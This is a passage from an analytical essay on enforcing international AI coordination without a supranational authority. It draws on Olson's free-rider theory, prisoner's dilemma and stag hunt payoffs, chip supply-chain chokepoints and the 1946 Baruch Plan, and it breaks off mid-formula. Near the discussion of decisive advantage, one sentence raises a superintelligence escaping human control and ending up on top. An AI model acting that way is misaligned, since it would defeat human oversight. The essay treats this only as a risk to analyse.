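# Can international AI coordination be enforced without a supranational authority?

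## Why rivals race when no one can stop them

International AI coordination is agreement among states, and among the companies that build AI, on limits to how fast or how far they develop it. A supranational authority is a body above states that can make binding decisions and compel states to obey them. No such authority exists for AI, and whether limits could hold without one is an open question. The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower work on frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of rival companies soon voiced support. But a firm that slows down may expect its rivals to carry on, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Governments have the same worry. The United States and China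 agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Restraint as a public good

If one developer's decision to slow down makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone is a little safer, including the rivals who kept going. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson defined it as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. A state that races while others hold back is free-riding, because it benefits from the safety their restraint creates without contributing to it.

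Olson argued that people with a common interest may not act on it, even if all of them are rational and would gain from success. Many political scientists at the time assumed they would. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but receives only a fraction of the benefit. In a large group that fraction is tiny, so members will not contribute unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate reward. Olson's result holds even when members agree perfectly about the goal, so every government could believe that racing is dangerous and still race. This is a collective-action problem, in which each actor's own interest leads the group to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

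Olson's first illustration was a competitive industry. The firms would all like a higher price, and they could have one if they all produced less. But a firm that cuts its output alone sells less at the same low price, so each firm produces more and they all earn less. His second illustration was the state. Citizens feel patriotism and need law and order, yet Olson observed that no major state in modern history had supported itself on voluntary contributions, so states collect taxes.

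Olson called this separate inducement a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether an actor contributes. It is clearer to use the term mainly for rewards and to speak of coercion when someone changes an actor's choice by threatening or imposing harm. Olson counted prestige as a reward, as well as money, because people can grant it to one member of a group and refuse it to another. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appealed to that motive in September 2026 when he proposed that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should both receive the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI, as *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) recounts.

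Small groups can sometimes get the good without coercion or selective incentives. By Olson's test, a member gains by paying for the good alone if F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, F is the fraction of V that goes to that member, and C is the cost of providing the good. Olson calls a group with at least one such member "privileged", and it will probably get the good. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for members to notice what the others do. It may get the good, but only with some coordination. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any single member contributes, and only coercion or selective incentives will work.

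Even a privileged group usually gets less of the good than would be best for the group. The member with the most at stake stops contributing when providing a little more is no longer worth it for that member alone, even if the others would gain from it. The others already benefit from what that member provides, so they have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it could explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the burden in NATO and the United Nations.

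### Ten states

In an example with ten states, a state that restrains itself gives up 3 units and provides a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. Its restraint produces 10 units of benefit for the group, but the state itself loses 2 overall, so it would need an inducement worth more than 2 to make restraint worthwhile. In Olson's terms, the test fails because F, at 1/10, is less than C/V, at 3/10.

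If *k* of the other states hold back, a state that races receives *k*, while a state that also holds back receives *k* + 1 − 3, or *k* − 2. Racing is therefore better by 2 whatever the other states do. If all ten states reason this way, they all race and each receives 0, although each would have received 7 if they had all held back.

The result depends on how the benefit is divided. If three states share the same 10, each receives about 3.3, slightly more than the cost, so each would hold back voluntarily. Unequal stakes can have the same effect in the larger group. If one of the ten states receives 4 of the 10, it gains 1 by holding back alone, and the other nine share the remaining 6 without holding back.

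In the equal case, if someone gives a state a reward *r* for restraint, holding back yields *k* − 2 + *r* and racing yields *k*, so restraint is the better choice when *r* is above 2. If someone instead imposes a penalty *p* on a state that races, racing yields *k* − *p* and holding back yields *k* − 2, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2. A reward of 2.5 therefore changes the comparison by the same amount as a penalty of 2.5.

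Rewards and penalties are very different to run, though. A reward that works goes to all ten states, so someone has to provide 25 in total, whereas a penalty that works is never imposed, because no state races. The punisher only has to keep the threat believable, but that can take a lot of resources, and more if a state tests the threat. A state also has to accept a reward, while a rival can impose a penalty on a state without that state's consent.

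When the money or the threat runs out, the underlying loss of 2 is still there and the states go back to racing. Until then, a state under threat has a reason to protect itself against the punishment, while a state receiving rewards has a reason to maintain its ability to race, since it is being paid not to use it.

### Two games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says the problem Olson described has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the original story, two prisoners each do better by testifying against the other, but when both testify, they get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. In a version with just two states, A and B, each state's restraint still subtracts 3 from its own payoff and adds 2 to both states' payoffs. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

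| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. So A races either way, and B does too, by the same reasoning. They end up in the bottom right cell, where both race, though both would prefer the top left, where both hold back. A promise from B to hold back does not help, even if A believes it completely, because A gets its highest payoff by racing when B holds back.

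Suppose instead that restraint makes anyone safer only if both states practice it, because a single racer is enough to cause the disaster. Each state then receives a benefit of 4 if both hold back and nothing otherwise, and a state that holds back still gives up 3.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A prefers to hold back if it expects B to do the same, since 1 is better than 0, and to race if it expects B to race. Its choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B holding back. The expected payoff from restraint is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−3), or 4*q* − 3, which is positive only when *q* is above 3/4. Two states that both want restraint can still race if each is only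 70 percent sure that the other will hold back. A believable promise helps a great deal here, and if trust is high enough, nobody needs to pay or punish anyone.

De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, draw a related distinction between situations where individual and collective interests diverge and those where they converge, and note that collective action is easier when they converge. Researchers disagree about which of the two games AI development resembles. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that under certain conditions everyone accelerates even though all would be better off with restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the answer depends on how great the risk of disaster is.

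### Joining, complying and punishing

An agreement has to get states to join, which is participation, and to keep its rules once they have joined, which is compliance. In a variant of the ten-state example, each state puts down a deposit of 2.5 and recovers it by holding back. A depositor that races while the other nine comply ends with 9 − 2.5, or 6.5, which is less than the 7 it would have had by complying. The deposit therefore gives depositors a reason to comply, and the states fund that incentive themselves. But a state that never puts down a deposit, and races while the other nine hold back, ends with 9, so the deposit does not solve participation.

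To bring in a state that has not joined, the members need a benefit they can reserve for one another or a penalty they are willing to impose on a state that broke no promise. But if membership alone earns the benefit, a state can sign, collect it and keep racing in secret. The benefit has to depend on conduct, and that requires verification, a way for members to check that others are keeping the agreement.

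A second distinction is between having authority over a state and being able to punish it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists international anarchy among the barriers to AI coordination because no global authority can enforce coordination. That is true, but an enforcer doesn't need authority. A court that fines a company has authority over it, meaning that the court's decision binds the company. A rival state that cuts off another state's trade has no such authority, but the loss of trade may still exceed 2, as may the harm a coalition can do.

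Without a supranational authority, enforcement mainly becomes less reliable. Each enforcer decides for itself when to act and whom to spare. It also bears the burden of acting while every other state shares the benefit, so punishment is itself a public good with a free-rider problem. Olson noticed a weakness in the most obvious threat, "if you do not contribute, I will stop contributing too." Carrying out the threat would hurt a member with a large stake in the good more than a small member, so the small member may not believe it. Similarly, the state that most fears an AI catastrophe may find it hardest to credibly threaten to race if others do.

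### Who is racing

The United States and China matter most. The leading American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the leading developers in China. Each of these companies is subject to a government. The US government could in principle end a race among American companies by law, whatever the companies promise, but no one has that power over the United States and China.

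The US and Chinese governments have had little official contact on AI. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, as of September 20, 2026 they had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In late September they announced a standing dialogue, called the Super Intelligence Dialogue by the White House and the AI Dialogue by Beijing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing its purpose in nearly the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to trade methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Straits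 Times report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This is a small group by Olson's standard. Olson cited research by John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. Subcommittees of the US Senate averaged 5.4 members. Two states, or half a dozen companies, would be a group of about that size or smaller. Size matters in Olson's theory as a proxy for whether members notice one another's conduct, and the United States and China can hardly fail to notice each other's large moves. If neither would gain by holding back alone, they form an intermediate group, for which Olson expected neither success nor failure, so his pessimistic conclusion about large groups does not apply to them.

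This shouldn't give us much comfort, because members of a small group can respond only to what they see, and AI companies keep their newest systems private for a time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

The other reason is that racing brings more than a free ride. Olson distinguished "inclusive" goods, which newcomers can share at little or no loss to existing members, from "exclusive" ones, such as the higher price in a market, where each extra sale by one firm is a sale lost to another. A lower risk of catastrophe is inclusive, but a lead in AI looks much more like an exclusive good, since a state can lead only if others are behind. A racer in the ten-state example only saves its 3, whereas in an AI race it may also take markets or military advantage from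 the states that held back, so the inducement to restrain it would have to be larger. Trump's remark about American leadership suggests that he counts losing the lead among the disadvantages of restraint.

### Who makes the chips

Frontier AI runs on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and operate it. Only a few developers are racing to build it, and almost every stage of chipmaking involves even fewer companies.

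Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon as the four largest designers of AI chips, but other companies manufacture the chips. MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, lists only two companies that can produce chips at 5 nanometers and below in volume, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. (The figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller is newer.) MacroPolo credits TSMC with 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and puts SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, at 7 nanometers, behind the leading edge. Chips below 7 nanometers require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

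An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, fast memory stacked beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. All three have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. The last scarce step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has secured roughly half of the 2026 output of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process.

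High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were the tightest bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the four big AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging capacity that year, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Much of the remaining processor production goes into phones and personal computers. A government could therefore limit AI chips by restricting this memory or packaging, while leaving most other electronics alone.

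The supply chain matters to Olson's problem because sellers can withhold chips, unlike safety. No one can exclude a racing state from the benefits of other states' restraint, but a few companies and the governments that regulate them can threaten to deny it the newest hardware or, as a selective incentive, reserve that hardware for states that hold back. This has less effect on chips that a state already owns. The countries that control the supply are also not neutral. Apart from SMIC, all of these manufacturers and designers have their headquarters in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and the more those governments use their position, the more reason China has to build its own supply chain.

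## The case for an authority that can compel

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that covenants "without the sword, are but words". He reasoned that when two parties exchange promises and one has to act first, that party has no assurance that the other will follow, because promises are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people also fear a power that can punish them. Without such a power, he concluded, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void.

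On this view, the power to punish is most valuable to a party that wants to keep its word. If the US government would like to slow AI development but suspects that China would carry on, an authority able to punish China would let the United States slow down first without gambling that China would follow. The same applies to China if the authority can punish the United States.

Hobbes argued for a sovereign over individuals but did not propose one over states. He wrote that kings face each other like gladiators, with their weapons pointed, but he thought people could live with this because rulers keep their subjects' industry going. Anyone who extends his reasoning to AI and calls for a sovereign over states has to argue that a race between states now endangers their subjects too.

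The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a case similar to Olson's in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herdsmen share a pasture, and each gets nearly all the proceeds from one more animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they add animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin added that appeals to conscience make matters worse, because those who respond lose out to those who don't. An AI company that slows down for moral reasons could likewise lose customers and engineers to one that doesn't. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. His example was compulsory taxation, which people grumble about but accept because voluntary taxes would favor those without a conscience.

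### Who pays for punishment

States could try to punish cheats themselves. Suppose one of the ten states in the earlier example starts to race, and the others would have to give up 4 units in total to impose a penalty large enough to stop it. Each state gains 1 unit if the cheat returns to restraint, so a state that punishes alone loses 3 overall. If the nine complying states share the burden equally, each gives up about 0.44 and has a net gain of about 0.56. But each would gain the full 1 if the other eight punished the cheat without its help. Every state therefore wants the cheat punished but waits for another state to do it, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

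Domestic governments get around this by collecting taxes in advance and paying police officers a salary, so that citizens don't have to decide whether to chase criminals themselves. An international authority with its own budget and staff could do the same. This would reduce the enforcement problem but not eliminate it, because someone would still have to penalize states that don't pay their dues. That is easier than penalizing states that race. A state saves 0.44 by withholding its share but gains 2 by racing, so a much smaller penalty is enough to make it pay. Missed payments are also much easier to detect than secret AI projects.

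### Shallow and deep treaties

States keep most of their treaties even though nobody can compel them to. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states generally intend to comply, and that most breaches come from ambiguous treaty language, governments' lack of capacity to carry out what they promised, or the time it takes to change an economy or a society. Sanctions are costly and do little about any of these causes. Chayes and Chayes preferred to manage compliance through clearer rules, openness, help for states that lack capacity, and procedures for settling disputes.

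George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered them in 1996, agreeing that compliance was high and enforcement rare but objecting to the inference that enforcement hardly matters. States choose which treaties to sign, and they often sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues called an agreement deep when it requires states to act very differently from how they otherwise would. A deep agreement offers larger gains but also a larger temptation to cheat, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

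In the ten-state example, a treaty that requires no restraint gets perfect compliance but produces nothing. Requiring half the restraint gives each state 3.5 and takes an inducement above 1, while requiring full restraint gives each state 7 and takes an inducement above 2. Someone looking only at compliance would rate the treaty requiring no restraint as highly as the one requiring full restraint.

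Both sides are probably right about different breaches. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose rules that rest on a limit on the computation a developer may use to train a model, and they acknowledge that better training methods would soon make any fixed number out of date. A country could break such a rule because it misread the latest version or lacked the staff to check its data centers, and punishing it would accomplish little. But a government that secretly trains a more powerful system to get ahead understands the rule and has the capacity to follow it. A treaty that stopped frontier development would be very deep in the sense of Downs and his colleagues, since several companies and at least two governments would have to give up something they are spending heavily to get. Good compliance with shallower treaties is therefore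 weak evidence that states would keep this one.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an authority of this kind for nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this was a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes formed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, rested on the premise that inspection would not be enough. One reason, according to The Spectator (1946) that June, was that inspectors would not always know what to look for.

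The consultants therefore wanted an international body to own the dangerous parts of the industry. Under their plan, an Atomic Development Authority within the United Nations would

- own and operate all mining and refining of the raw materials for nuclear fuel, and all production of material that could go into a bomb, including the existing American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge;
- have a monopoly on every activity with military applications, including research on atomic weapons;
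- supply national power plants with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb, and license and inspect those plants.

Giving an international authority sole ownership of enrichment plants makes violations easier to recognize, because any national plant is then a violation. If states may run their own plants, an inspector has to work out what each one is for.

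The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, in what the consultants called a "strategic balance", so that no single country would be left with all of them if the system broke down. This was meant to reassure governments that joining would not leave them defenseless.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as US representative, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His version returned mining and refining to private industry, so that the authority would own or manage only the activities most dangerous to world security. He also made punishment central, calling in his speech for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). Zaidi and Dafoe note that this included the possibility of atomic attack. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable in which the Australian minister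 Evatt relayed the speech, also includes Baruch's suggestion that the United Nations could punish individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg.

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto punishment on this scale. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic matters only. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. The speech was well received, but many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

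Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal that reversed most of this.

| | Baruch Plan (United States) | Gromyko Plan (Soviet Union) |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months |
| **American bombs** | Given up at the end, once controls were working | Given up at the start |
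| **International body** | An authority that owns or manages dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | Two committees under the Security Council, one for exchanging information and one for compliance |
| **Punishment** | International | Left to each country's own laws |
| **Veto** | Removed for atomic matters | Kept |

The order of the steps was at least as serious an obstacle as the veto. N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported that Baruch offered to have the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once adequate controls were in place. Before then, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and its progress. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, remarked that these were the Soviets' only two cards, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this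 a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked out after the early stages having given up very little. The order Gromyko proposed had the opposite defect, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could be sure that nobody else was building any.

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. The plan would have removed the veto, but it needed the consent of the Soviet Union, the state it was meant to restrain. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

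### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and does not appear to have feared an arms race. The Soviet documents in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

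Many American officials were no keener on the plan. They expected to stay ahead for years, and some thought of the bomb as "the winning weapon". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost any hope it had for the plan and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda.

The Hobbesian argument assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race and lack only a way to trust each other. It is doubtful that either government preferred restraint in 1946, at least on terms the other could accept. An authority can solve a prisoner's dilemma, but it is much less useful when states would rather race.

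Even two sincere governments would have faced a further obstacle. The United States needed enough access to be sure the Soviet Union had no secret program, and the Soviet Union feared that the United States would use this access to choose bombing targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied one side without seeming like an existential threat to the other. They think better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome, and that a different outcome would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or far less conflict over Europe and Asia.

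Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the episode that radical proposals can become official policy when leaders are frightened enough, and that even hard-headed people may support them, but that this support can vanish quickly. AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in several respects. Private companies lead its development, and it already has uses across the economy. Nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state can reliably strike back after an attack, while AI has no obvious plateau. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought the nuclear supply chain easier to control without disrupting industry, although the small number of companies that make advanced chips and memory narrows that difference. However, they judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have less starkly opposed interests than the two superpowers did. They also warn that these lessons come from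 a single case.

### What an AI authority could do to a state that refused

Current proposals for AI borrow different parts of the 1946 design. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that relies on licensing. A global registry would track advanced chips from the factory to the user. Sellers would have to check their customers, and the chips themselves could limit the size of a training run or stop working unless the owner renewed a license. Regulators could seize illegal chips and fine data centers.

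All of these could work against a company in a member state. If a great power refused to join, however, the authority could not seize or fine anything there without entering the country's territory. It could ask its members to stop selling chips to that country, and any locked chips the country already owned might stop working when their licenses expired. Chips without locks would keep running, as would any the country made for itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments are ready to accept such a system, and they say parts of the technology still need development.

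An inspectorate would have less power. Guterres earlier proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Inspectors can report publicly that a state has broken its promises or refused them entry, but other governments then have to decide how to respond.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare several options, including an "International Monopoly", the proposal closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal design. They argue that it would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits on national programs, though it might erode national sovereignty. Presumably, as in 1946, this is because monitors would only have to find out whether a national project exists, rather than check what each permitted project is doing. If a great power refused to join,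 however, the members would have a joint project but no monopoly, and they might feel obliged to race against that rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it too early to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than verified limits or a regime that stops the technology from spreading. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

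### The call from Bridgetown

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He wanted countries to develop it within a year and set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and support for countries that need help carrying these out.

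None of these would let anyone order a state to stop developing AI, or punish it for refusing. Oversight here means that someone independent examines the models. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that accountability must reach the companies that build AI. His immediate request was for member states to begin discussions, and he did not ask for a body with power over the companies' governments. The framework is much closer to Chayes and Chayes's position in the older debate than to Baruch's.

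The summit did produce two more forceful ideas. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. But individual states would apply both measures, and Mottley's would protect a country from a model without stopping anyone from building it.

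Governments have shown little sign of wanting to go further. GDN Online reported that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty. At a summit in New Delhi that February, the US delegation had warned against centralized control of AI, according to AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026).

### Creating it, using it and controlling it

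An obvious objection is that this argument is circular. States need an authority because they can't cooperate, but they would have to cooperate to create one. Hardin's majority can bind a minority only because a government already governs both, whereas no majority of states can bind the United States or China against their will.

A fairly good reply is that agreeing once to an institution is easier than resisting temptation every day, especially if the treaty takes effect only when every essential state has joined. In the two-state prisoner's dilemma above, a state that holds back alone gets −1, so neither would go ahead without the other. A state that refuses to join therefore can't expect a free ride. It can get 0 from a mutual race or 1 from mutual restraint under an authority that punishes cheats, so it should join. The reply is weaker with ten states. Nine of them would each get 6 by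 going ahead without the tenth, which is better than the 0 they get from racing, so the tenth may stay out and expect to get 9. The AI race has two dominant countries, so it is closer to the two-state case. But even if both were willing to join, they would still have to agree on who gives up what first, and the Baruch Plan failed over that.

Hobbes thought that people could also acquire a sovereign by conquest, and some people in the 1940s thought an international authority could be imposed by force too. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had also urged the United States to threaten war. The American public was weary of war and did not want another, and an authority imposed by threat would hardly be mutual coercion mutually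 agreed upon.

Even if states did create the authority, it might still be unable to coerce a nuclear power short of war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann criticized Baruch's fixation on the veto for a related reason, and Wallace made the point in public. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, up to declaring war, with or without a veto. Removing the veto would not have given them any new means of punishment.

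Supporters can answer that a penalty can work without defeating a state, as long as the state loses more than it gains by cheating, and that the loss of trade or chips might be enough. A binding decision would also require every member to act at the same time, which helps with the second-order problem even if the authority has no forces of its own. This argument is persuasive when the gain from cheating is modest, but less so if cheating could bring a decisive lead, since a state may accept years of sanctions for that and might soon be too strong for anyone to punish. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) could move international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". If they are right, the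 world could end up with an authority anyway, but one that nobody else agreed to, and a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself be at the top. That strengthens the case for building an authority before the race is decided, though the authority would still be no more able to stop a determined nuclear power.

The last worry is that the authority would abuse its power. Whoever controlled an authority that could stop every AI project in the world, or that ran the only advanced one, would have great power. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation in 1946, expected that any international body would probably be American in practice. Hardin acknowledged the old question of who watches the watchers, and thought the answer was to find ways to keep them honest.

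A narrow mandate would help, as would shared control over staff and facilities. Baruch limited his demand to atomic matters, and the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants spread their plants around the world so that nobody could capture them all. These safeguards have drawbacks. A veto lets a great power block justified decisions against itself as well as abusive ones, which is why Baruch wanted to remove it and Gromyko didn't. Spreading out the plants would also have given each host country a plant it could seize.

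## The case for agreements that enforce themselves

An agreement can hold without a higher authority if each party gains by joining it and by keeping it. Supporters of such self-enforcing agreements rely on two mechanisms. One is reciprocity, in which each side shows restraint as long as the other does and responds to a breach in kind. The other is a club, whose members share a benefit and withhold it from everyone else.

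### Reciprocity

The prisoner's dilemma between states A and B ended in a race because each chose only once. If they choose again every year, each can make its restraint depend on what the other did the year before. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and a year of mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races while the other holds back gets 5, and the other gets 0. Each state announces that it will hold back until the other races, and will then race forever.

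A state that cheats gains 2 in the first year, when it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later year, when it gets 1 instead of 3. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on δ, the weight the state puts on next year compared with this year. This weight is between 0 and 1, and it is low if the government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

- Holding back is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
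- Cheating is worth 5 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 for holding back and 5 − 4δ for cheating, so holding back is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment)

where the temptation is the payoff from racing alone (5), the reward is the payoff from mutual restraint (3) and the punishment is the payoff from a mutual race (1). A state with a weight of 0.8 gets 15 by holding back and 9 by cheating, so it has no need of an authority to keep it honest.

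The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane examined when such threats work between real governments in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They thought reciprocity works better when governments look far ahead, the stakes are similar from one round to the next, and each side has reliable information about the other's actions and learns quickly when those actions change. Reciprocity is harder when more states are involved, because they may not be able to identify a cheater or punish it without hurting everyone else.

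The United States and China can expect to deal with each other for decades, but AI fits the other conditions less well. The stakes are unlikely to stay level, because a year in which one side is close to a major advance matters far more than an ordinary year. If the gain from cheating in that year is 20 instead of 2, while the loss in each later year is still 2, the weight on the future has to be at least 0.91 for the agreement to hold. A government could comply for years while planning to cheat when a major advance was close.

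Slow detection has a similar effect. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) includes a detection lag, the time before the other side can notice a breach and respond to it. If the lag in the example is three years, the cheater collects 5 three times before the punishment starts, and the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.79.

The threat to race forever is also hard to believe. After a breach, both states would be better off if they forgave it and started again, and they know this in advance. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett therefore looks for punishments that the injured side would want to carry out. Under one such strategy, called Getting-Even, if A races for a year, it must then hold back for a year while B races, and afterwards both hold back again. B does not want to forgive early, because it gets 5 in the year of punishment.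 A gets 5 and then 0, compared with 3 and 3 if it had complied, so it does at least as well by complying if it values next year's payoff at least 2/3 as much as this year's. For AI, this would mean letting the side that kept its word catch up before the limits applied to both again.

### When one breach is enough

This assumes that the cheating state will still be vulnerable when the punishment begins. Many people who favor racing expect the winner to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents this outlook as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. If those payoffs were repeated every year, the required weight would again be 0.5. But the first state to gain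 a decisive advantage would have no reason to fear punishment the next year.

Suppose a state that cheats in the earlier example has a probability *w* of winning outright. If it wins, it gets 5 every year from then on, and if it fails, it gets the usual 1. Its average payoff in later years is 1 + 4*w*, so the required weight becomes 0.5/(1 − *w*). With a 25 percent chance of winning, the weight has to be at least 0.67. With a 50 percent chance, it has to be 1, so the state must care about the distant future as much as about today. Above 50 percent, no weight is enough, and patience becomes a reason to cheat, because a patient state values a permanent win more.

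Reciprocity therefore depends on how likely a breach is to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building the most capable AI first would let a state dominate the others, and they argue that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including losing control of the AI. A government that shares these views expects to gain less from cheating. But a government that overestimates its chance of dominating the others is as dangerous to the agreement as one that really could.

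### A long future makes bargaining harder

Fearon argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. A small advantage in the terms of a thirty-year treaty lasts thirty years, so each side has more reason to hold out for better terms.

Fearon models the negotiations as a war of attrition, in which two states each wait for the other to concede the better of two deals. Unless one side gives in at once, the expected delay is

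(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

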